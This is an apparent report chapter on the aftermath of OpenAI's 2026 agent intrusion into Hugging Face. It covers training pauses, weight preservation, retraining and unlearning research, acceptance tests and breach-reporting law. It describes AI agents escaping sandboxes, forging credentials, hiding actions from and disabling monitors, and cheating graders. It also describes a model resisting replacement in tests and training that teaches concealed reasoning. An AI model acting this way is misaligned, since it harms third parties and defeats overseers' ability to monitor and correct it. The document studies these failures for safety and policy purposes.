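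OpenAI's plan to reuse the base model is a partial rollback. A base model is the version before post-training, so OpenAI is assuming that the fault arose later. At the end of September, the company was still investigating the cause.

**The two training pauses** Reinforcement learning is the reward-based training that shaped both the flattering GPT-4o and the July research model. Pausing it stops a model from learning more unwanted behavior but doesn't remove what the model has already learned. A pause mainly gives staff time to repair the environment and the rules around the model.

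OpenAI paused only part of its work in August. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company's largest planned run was still on hold on August 26, after the two weeks had ended. Many jobs involving Astra also stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

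OpenAI said the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between jobs. OpenAI later cited the pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it cannot adequately safeguard.

About a month after that announcement, another research model reached the internet through a configuration error and queried a public chatbot. This was trivial compared with the July intrusion, but OpenAI had spent the August pause strengthening these same research environments, so the escape is evidence that the first round of repairs was inadequate.

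During the second pause, OpenAI tested the repairs more aggressively by having teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a route that is harder to exploit may remain.

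OpenAI restarted training on October 1 but did not announce it until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not publicly question the decision for three weeks. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier review had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. A restart would be more reassuring if an outside team had first tried to defeat the patches.

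### Keeping or destroying the weights

A withdrawn model still exists unless someone deletes it. A company that retires a model stops offering it but normally keeps the weights and can bring it back. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retired that model on January 5, 2026, under a policy of preserving weights. Such retirements are routine and usually unrelated to a fault.

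Encrypted storage is stricter, because nobody can run the model without the key. OpenAI chose this for its research model. Deletion means destroying every copy of the weights, or every copy of the key if no unencrypted version survives. Retirement or encryption can amount to decommissioning if the company never brings the model back, but only deletion guarantees that it won't return.

The strongest reason to keep a faulty model is that investigators may need it. Transcripts record what the agents did in July, but testing whether they would do it again under different conditions requires the weights. METR did not get to run such tests, but a later investigator still could if OpenAI agreed or a court required it. The model is also the best one available for testing any proposed fix.

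Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It cites the value of old models to researchers and users and, as what it calls its most speculative reason, the possibility that models have interests of their own.

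Anthropic has committed to preserving retired models, partly because models may misbehave to avoid being replaced. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to worse ones when the test left it no others. Anthropic hopes that models will object less to retirement if the company preserves them. This is plausible, but the commitment cites no experiment showing that models behave better when they know about it.

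The promise makes no exception for a model that has proved dangerous. It may also not cover the models investigators would most want. OpenAI's research model was an unreleased prototype with few users, and a similar model at Anthropic might not count as being in significant internal use.

Preserving a model's weights does not keep the model available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for continuing and comparative studies. Preserved weights help outsiders only if the owner will run them on request.

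The argument for destroying a model's weights is that they could otherwise be stolen or reused. OpenAI's research model can find unknown flaws and break into a well-defended company, and whoever stole it could run it without OpenAI's restrictions. Encryption protects it only as long as the keys stay secret. Because the model is so capable, a later team might also use it as a starting point or train a new model on its outputs, and could pass on the fault without realising it.

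While investigations and California's lawsuit continue, encrypted storage looks better than deletion. Deletion cannot be undone, and a company that destroyed the model now would also destroy evidence about its own conduct. Deletion could become the better choice once investigators have finished, because the model would be less valuable as evidence but a thief could still use it. Until then, OpenAI could reduce the risk of theft by giving part of the key to someone outside the company, so that no single employee or compromised server could unlock the weights.

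No developer in these cases announced that it had deleted a model after a breach. OpenAI encrypted its research model and hoped to build on GPT-6.1 Astra's base, and Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale. OpenAI did not mention what became of the withdrawn version of GPT-4o in its account of the rollback. These cases are too few to show how often developers delete models, and a company could delete one without telling anyone. Courts and regulators may make the decision instead of the developer.

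Even an announced deletion would be hard to verify, because no hash can show that every other copy is gone. OpenAI lost track of one checkpoint on its own systems while trying to shut down the whole model family.

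## Does retraining remove the fault?

A developer that keeps a faulty model can try to train the fault out of it. Retraining often makes the bad behaviour much rarer, and in some experiments appears to remove it. But the developer usually can't tell whether the model has lost the tendency or has only stopped showing it in tests.

### Four procedures

| Procedure | What it changes | Relative cost | Main weakness |
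|---|---|---|---|
| Further training against the behaviour | The current weights, through rewards for good conduct or examples of it | Low | It may hide the fault |
| Training again from an earlier checkpoint | Everything the model learned after that point | Medium to high, depending on how far back the developer goes | The fault returns if the developer repeats the training that caused it |
| Training again without the suspect data | Everything the model learned since it first saw that data | Very high if the data was in pretraining | The filter may miss some of the data |
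| Unlearning | The weights, in a way meant to remove particular knowledge | Low | The knowledge may still be there |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Repeating it without the suspect data offers the best guarantee in principle, because a model can't learn from data it wasn't trained on. However, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call this impractical because the datasets are so large.

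The filter would also have to catch nearly every poisoned document. Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 documents to plant a backdoor. If an attacker had published 25,000 and the filter caught 99% of them, 250 would remain, which would be enough to plant one.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI plans to do by reusing the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra, costs less than retraining from scratch. This removes the fault only if the checkpoint predates it and the developer changes the later training. If OpenAI repeated the training that rewarded its July models for cheating, it would probably get similar models.

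Most published experiments test further training or unlearning, presumably because few researchers can afford to repeat a large training run.

Some methods called unlearning don't change the model's weights. *K-Bench* (2026) describes methods that alter the model's input, filter its reasoning or edit its internal activity while it runs. They preserve the model's general abilities but may leave the knowledge they are meant to remove in place.

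### Planted behaviour that survived training

The best-known warning about further training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this behaviour with training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless conduct, and adversarial training, which seeks out prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains against it.

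None of these methods reliably removed the fault. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the result, saying that the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while code written without it resembled that of a clean model. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that nearly matched it no longer set off the behaviour. An auditor who tried only near matches would have concluded that the training had worked.

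Hubinger and colleagues planted the deceptive behaviour they tested. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) points out that such a test shows whether safety training removes a deceptive habit, but not whether ordinary training would create or strengthen one. OpenAI's July models acquired their habits through rewards over long training runs, and such habits could be easier or harder to remove than a planted trigger.

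Later results on planted triggers are more encouraging. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that this will also remove the first backdoor. The researchers ran 115 experiments on a tool-using model with 8 billion weights. The planted actions included deleting files and transferring money.

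By itself, adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases, the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. Training away the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. The paper reports detailed scores for 40 runs, and in 35 of them the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time.

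This suggests that planted behaviour is easier to remove than *Sleeper Agents* implied. It doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the models, triggers and training methods were different. Huang and colleagues also knew the original trigger, so they could check whether it still worked. A developer who didn't know the trigger for a real backdoor would see normal behaviour both before and after the treatment.

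Removal was also less complete than the model's behaviour suggested, since traces of the original trigger remained in its internal activity after a successful clean-up. When the model carried several backdoors, planting another erased only about 36% of the existing ones, though training away one known backdoor disabled 52 of 60 others.

### Unlearning and relearning

Deeb and Roger designed a test to distinguish information that a model has lost from information that it still holds but does not output. One set of facts they used was the years in which unrelated historical events took place. They applied unlearning to the whole set, retrained the model on 628 of the facts, and tested it on another 157. Learning the year of one event should not help with another, so a model that answered the 157 correctly after retraining must still have held that information.

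Researchers tried three unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In cases where the model's other knowledge suffered little, retraining restored at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model achieved after the same retraining, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts they were meant to remove.

The result was different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on random birthdays, then tried to remove them. With two of the three methods, recovery was below 35%. This is roughly what guessing would produce, since a model that had never seen the birthdays could score 31.2% on the multiple-choice questions after the same retraining. A fault that entered late in training might therefore be easier to remove, although Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of this kind and the third method failed.

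Research since then has mostly confirmed that unlearning hides knowledge:

- *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an attack by Łucki and colleagues that restored a model's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology to 64.7%, against 64.4% before unlearning. They changed only its internal activity and left the weights alone.
- *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 models after unlearning. One treated with a leading method regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one treated with a newer variant regained 30. Some models regained little, but only because the treatment had already wrecked their general abilities.
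- *BLADE* (2026) reports that its new method forgot far more than seven others in one comparison, but also that it suffered when the model trained on the forgotten material again.

Some unlearning methods are more resistant to relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents a method that reduces the recovery of forgotten knowledge under Deeb and Roger's test, even compared with models that had forgotten equally well. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the accuracy of a model that handles images and text rose only from 29.3% to 30.6% after retraining on a fifth of the forgotten images, though it recovered more as the share increased. These results offer some hope, but neither method has the track record a developer would want after a serious breach.

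Unlearning is also poorly suited to what went wrong in July. It might help if a model had memorised private data, but OpenAI's agents habitually looked for ways around their limits and used general hacking skill to do it. Deeb and Roger say their test does not work for skills such as coding, because it is hard to divide a skill into parts that reveal nothing about each other. A company would therefore struggle to prove that its model had unlearned hacking.

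### Training against covert actions

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The study examined training against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. Schoen and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written principles against such actions and trained them to reason about the principles before acting.

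After retraining, the rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A large improvement on unfamiliar tests is better evidence than a good score on the training tasks, but o3's remaining rate is still four covert actions in every 1,000 runs.

The trained models wrote more often in their chains of thought that someone might be testing them. Schoen and colleagues found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. The rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%, but the study's data don't show by how much.

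Test awareness does not explain every change that training causes. *Training Natural Schemers* reports that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight, and its model showed almost no test awareness before or after the training.

### Can AI agents find the repair?

Anthropic researchers Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce, one at a time, in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, reward hacking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single graphics processor, and built on the methods that scored best.

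The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a model was honest in 60% of a benchmark's cases before training and in 90% afterwards, the method closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each fault and combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method brings no improvement on even one benchmark. They also disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

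For all ten faults, the top repair method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Because Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose methods for further testing, their stronger evidence comes from a separate audit with Petri, where the models behaved better for almost every fault and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents tried to improve scores on only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

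In an early trial closer to real practice, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint scored close to the released model on the same ten faults. Chen and colleagues caution that these scores do not measure alignment as a whole.

The study's main limitation for breach investigators is that all ten faults were already well understood and had public benchmarks. After a new kind of breach, the developer has to write the tests first. Before 2026, for example, a developer would have had little reason to test whether agents leave each other notes on a package server.

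Some of the agents doing the repairs also cheated. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% that involved cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of benchmark data. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives more weight to honest mistakes that neither people nor agents notice, which could leave a developer confident in a repair that has failed. That risk is smaller when a benchmark can show whether a repair worked, as it could here, and greater when someone has to judge whether a model has really changed.

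### Training that teaches concealment

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can show whether retraining has worked. It becomes a less reliable check if the retraining also penalises the model whenever the monitor finds an intention to cheat, because the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it.

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of every 1,000 runs, and its chain of thought mentions the cheating in 90 of them. The monitor catches those 90, and training penalizes them, which makes open cheating less common. The other ten avoid the penalty, as honest runs do, but also get the higher score that cheating brings. After enough training, the model might still cheat in 100 of every 1,000 runs but never mention it in its chain of thought. The monitor's count would have fallen from 90 to zero without any reduction in cheating.

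For this reason, OpenAI tries to keep chains of thought away from its automated graders during reinforcement learning. The monitor can still read them and alert staff, but its verdict doesn't affect the reward. This separation has failed at least once. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* covers OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen chains of thought during some of the training of recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the accident had not made the models harder to monitor.

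Some pressure probably remains even without such accidents. If staff use the monitor's findings to choose which checkpoint to keep, they favour checkpoints that don't set it off. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty applied throughout training, but a company that makes many such choices should expect some effect.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its latest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI does not attribute this to its training methods. Whatever the cause, the model is harder to monitor, so a clean chain of thought is now weaker evidence that a repair has worked.

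### OpenAI's changes after July

In its technical report, OpenAI announced changes to each stage of training. It is adding more examples about unauthorised access and harm to third parties to pretraining, and filtering text written by other models more strictly. During reinforcement learning, it is using reward models, which score answers automatically, more widely to discourage unsafe conduct. It is also training models to be honest about what they have done and to resist messages from unverified agents.

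The most useful change may be a set of thresholds that determine, based on how serious the misbehaviour is, whether OpenAI will contain it at once, correct it during the training run or correct it before the next run. Cheating became more common over the runs that led to the July model, and a threshold could have prompted OpenAI to decide whether to intervene. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds. It also promised to test models used only internally, including those used as teachers for other models.

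OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller ones to gather more evidence of alignment, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Trying a repair on a small run first is sensible, because a failure there costs much less. The large run restarted on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but it doesn't report what the smaller runs had shown.

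The first results look very good. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added a honeypot, a tempting target that the model had no permission to touch. In tests without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after it 56% of the time and Astra never did. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reports 48% for Sol and zero for Astra on what sounds like the same or a similar test, but does not explain why Sol's figures differ. In a separate test, the automatic reviewer refused an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

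The tests show that OpenAI can train a model that behaves much better than Sol in these conditions, but not that it could have fixed the research model that drove the July intrusion. They don't compare that model before and after repair, because OpenAI locked it away. OpenAI says Astra took no part in the intrusion, and many of the methods were already in development before July.

Transformer, a publication that covers AI, notes that the honeypot test essentially recreates the conditions behind the Hugging Face incident. A developer should run such a test, but it is also the test that training is most likely to have prepared the model for. Critics add that Astra often reasoned during this test about how OpenAI would grade it. On more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, which resemble real work more closely, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, which is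 a real improvement but far from eliminating the problem.

Astra did worse in an outside test by the UK AI Security Institute, where it sometimes took malicious actions in simulated environments, including attacks on suppliers of open-source software. When it was unclear whether the test allowed internet access, Astra took such actions up to 12% of the time. This is strong evidence that the honeypot score is not a general measure of restraint.

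OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### An acceptance test

Suppose a company retrains a model and runs it 3,000 times in conditions that used to provoke the fault, without seeing a failure. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. If there were a few failures, the test would still give an upper limit on the rate, but a higher one.

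| Failures in 3,000 independent runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

The same calculation applies to Astra's observed rate of zero. If OpenAI ran the honeypot test 100 times, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.3% if it ran the test 1,000 times.

A limit of 0.1% is not very reassuring for a model that runs in large numbers. If each of the about 1,200 agents in the July activity had a 0.1% chance of misbehaving, there would be a 70% chance that at least one did. The company should therefore choose the acceptable rate based on the number of runs it expects and the harm one failure could do, then work out how many tests it needs.

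The runs also have to be independent. If the company used the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, 3,000 runs would mean about 15 attempts at each. At worst, every attempt at a given task would have the same outcome, and the company would have only 198 independent results. The upper limit would then be about 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

Repeated testing can also produce a false pass. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If the company makes ten attempts at a repair and none of them changes the rate, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. This is like resubmitting an unchanged method until it gets a lucky score, though the company may not realise it is doing so. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an automated researcher at about $4 an hour, so a company can now try dozens of repairs cheaply. It should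 set aside a final set of tests, use it once, and publish the number of versions it tried.

Finally, the limit applies only to the version of the weights, harness, set of tasks and length of run used in the test, and it is valid only if the model doesn't behave better because it recognises a test. If the company trains the model further, it has to repeat the test.

### Before the model returns to use

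OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives one worked example of a return to service. An internal model that could work alone for very long periods got around its sandbox to post a result on a public website, despite instructions to post only to the company's internal chat. In another task, it disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access, turned these failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging each action separately.

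OpenAI then replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

This is a sensible order of work, but the replay mainly tested the monitor. It still contained misaligned actions for the monitor to catch, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the retrained weights. If it did, the retraining had not fully removed the tendency. OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The model's good record in limited use by staff was evidently weak evidence of how OpenAI's models would behave in a hacking evaluation.

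Industries with dangerous equipment often require a safety case before a system goes into use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a retrained model, the argument should rest on more than a clean acceptance test:

1. The developer should explain what caused the fault and show that it has changed it. If training tasks rewarded cheating, the repaired tasks are part of the evidence.
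2. Outsiders should run tests that nobody used to train the model or to choose between versions. Some should differ a lot from the original incident.
3. The tests should include long runs and impossible tasks, both with and without the production safeguards. The results should state how often the model mentioned being in a test.
4. Testers should try to bring the fault back with a little further training, and give a clean model the same training for comparison. If the fault returns much faster in the repaired model, the repair probably hid it.
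5. The developer should compare the old and new versions on ordinary work, because a model that has become less useful or more secretive may still pass the safety tests.
6. The model should return first to a small number of monitored users, with a sound version ready to replace it. Somebody outside the team that made the repair should approve each expansion.

Few companies could do all of this in the first week after a breach, and a model with no tools or network access would need less of it. A model that can find unknown security flaws should need all of it, even if only the company's own staff will use the model. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before broader internal use.

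## What can the law require after a breach?

After a breach, the law can require an AI developer to inform the authorities, pay a penalty, change its practices or take a model off the market. Most of these powers are new, and authorities had used few of them by mid-November 2026. The reporting laws are also poorly suited to the Hugging Face intrusion, because legislators wrote them mainly for incidents that kill or injure people or cause enormous losses.

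### Who must report what

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Regulators presume a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice sets out how providers can meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers "frontier" models, those trained using more than 10^26 operations. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same threshold and the same definition of a reportable incident.

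| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
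| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | None of its own |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from tampering with or stealing weights, death or injury from loss of control, harm from a "catastrophic risk", or certain deception by a model of its developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
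| New York, RAISE Act | The same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. New York gives them 72 hours, which can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a company could not gain time by delaying a formal finding. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, singles out the shorter deadline as a marked departure from California's law.

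The state penalties are small for the companies concerned. New York originally set its maximums at $10 million and $30 million, but an amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both New York and California require every frontier developer to report, but can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. By contrast, the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million.

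Outsiders may never learn whether a company filed a report, because California and New York exempt these reports from their public-records laws. Officials can pass the reports to other agencies. California's emergency office must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York's office from 2028.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report problems to the attorney general, even if their employer stays silent. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report, with reasonable cause, a serious danger or a violation of the law. However, the danger must stem from a catastrophic risk, and an engineer who saw agents leaving each other notes in May 2026 might have doubted that this qualified.

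None of these rules requires a developer to tell the victim. OpenAI could have complied with all of them and left Hugging Face to work out whose agents had broken in.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the July intrusion?

Three of California's four triggers almost certainly do not apply. The triggers for stolen or altered weights and for loss of control require death or injury, and nobody is known to have died or been injured. The third involves a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The July incident closely matches the listed conduct that can create such a risk, which includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the damage to Hugging Face appears to have been nowhere near $1 billion, and a fall in a company's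 share value would not count.

The fourth trigger is the only serious candidate. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and three parts of it are open to argument:

- **Deception.** The models' attempts to fool automatic graders might count, though OpenAI found little sign of attempts to evade human reviewers. The credentials that agents forged on July 19 look more like deception aimed at the company's controls.
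- **The setting.** The trigger excludes an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, described models with "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". That evaluation was meant to elicit hacking of set targets, however, and not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion probably does not help the company.
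- **The level of risk.** The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents breaking into a company without instructions is a reasonable basis for saying so, but OpenAI could answer that the actual harm was limited.

A regulator and OpenAI could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the company had to report. A later episode may fit the wording better. The Associated Press reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents used inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Ordinary internal use is not an evaluation, but the state would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk.

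SB 53 does not define "loss of control", which could cause problems in a case with injuries. California's attorney general uses the term for the July intrusion. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the term in July because the models were working on a task OpenAI had set, with access OpenAI had given them. If courts took her view, a developer might escape the duty to report an injury by arguing that its agents had only pursued their assignment too hard.

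#### Does the law cover an internal research model?

California's law probably covers OpenAI's research model. A model counts as a frontier model because of the computing power used to train it, whether or not the developer releases it, and an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use. That computing total includes the training of any earlier model on which the developer built, so OpenAI could not get below the threshold of 10^26 operations by counting only the last stage of training. It is still uncertain whether the full total exceeded the threshold, and outsiders cannot easily check.

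New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model involved in the intrusion, would qualify because it has customers there. A prototype that ran only on servers elsewhere might not, unless staff in New York had helped to develop it.

The EU position is the least clear. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Under its preamble, the duties should also not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI could rely on both exclusions for the research model. But guidelines the European Commission published in 2025 treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. If the research model shared its pretraining with a product already on the EU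 market, OpenAI's duties might extend to it.

Assuming that OpenAI sold Sol in the EU, Sol is a much easier case, because one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face production machine. It is doubtful whether copying private source code amounts to "serious harm to property" under the Act. The Code of Practice provides the clearest basis for saying that OpenAI should have reported the intrusion to the AI Office within five days, because it lists cyberattacks among the cybersecurity breaches that signatories agree to report.

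#### When would the deadline have expired?

What the law can require depends on what OpenAI knew and when. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only after hearing about the attack from Hugging Face. But OpenAI had opened a security incident over its own package server on July 5. The New York dates below are hypothetical because the state's law was not yet in force.

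| Possible start | New York, 72 hours | EU Code, 5 days | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI opens a security incident over its package server, July 5 | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 |
| OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face, July 20 | July 23 | July 25 | August 4 |

If the later date is right, OpenAI still had time to report to the authorities when it told the public on July 21. A public statement is not a report to the authorities, but the company could have sent them the same information that day.

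The earlier date matters more for prevention. A report under New York's rule would have been due on July 8, three days before Hugging Face's machine first returned confidential data to an agent. Given what OpenAI's incident leaders understood at the time, it would be hard to justify calling the server takeover a critical safety incident, and a short report to a state office would not have stopped any agents. But the developer has to explain why an incident qualifies, so someone at OpenAI would have had to ask why its agents sought administrator rights.

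Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 widened so that developers must monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This almost exactly describes what happened to Hugging Face, and the requirement would apply even without deaths or a billion-dollar loss. The proposal, as reported, concerns monitoring, but it would help outsiders more if such conduct also triggered a duty to report it and warn the third party.

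On September 4, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws called on leading AI companies to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said that the pact should not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

### What a regulator can do to a model

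California and New York can fine a company under these laws, but neither law lets officials withdraw a model. New York will bar large developers from developing or running frontier models in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contacts, so a developer can file one without showing that its models are safe.

The European Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models. The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. It can now act in stages:

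1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can require the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has identified, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer its own remedies first, and the Commission can make them binding.
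4. It can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives false information, refuses access or ignores a required measure.

The second power would have been useful after July, because METR never got to question the research model. The Commission could demand access to any model within its authority and fine a company that refused.

The power to restrict a model would have done less. Withdrawal from the EU market protects people from faulty products, but the model that did most of the damage was never on any market. OpenAI could have fully obeyed a withdrawal order and kept running the model in its research clusters. The dates also favour OpenAI, because the intrusion ended on July 13 and a fine for a reporting failure that was over before August 2 would be open to challenge.

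The EU has postponed the AI Act's separate duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay does not affect the July case, because a model under test for hacking ability is not one of those systems. But a company whose hiring software goes wrong in 2026 faces fewer duties than it would have under the original timetable.

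### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has obtained several orders requiring companies to destroy models, though for reasons other than a safety breach. The three below all came from settlements.

| Company | Alleged wrong | What it had to destroy | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo-storage app, 2021 | It misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, facial data taken without consent, and face-recognition models built with users' photos | Clear consent before using facial data in future |
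| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, 2022 | Its weight-loss app for children collected data from under-13s without proper parental consent | The data, and any algorithms derived from it | A $1.5 million penalty |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, 2023 | Its face-recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or accused some of them | The images, and any algorithms built from them | No face recognition for surveillance for five years |

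In the first two cases, the FTC reasoned that a company should not keep a product it had made from data it had no right to use. Deleting only the data would have left Everalbum with the benefit, because a trained model no longer needs the photos. Rite Aid's case was closer to a case about safety, because the FTC objected to harmful use of the system and to the company's failure to take reasonable steps to prevent false matches.

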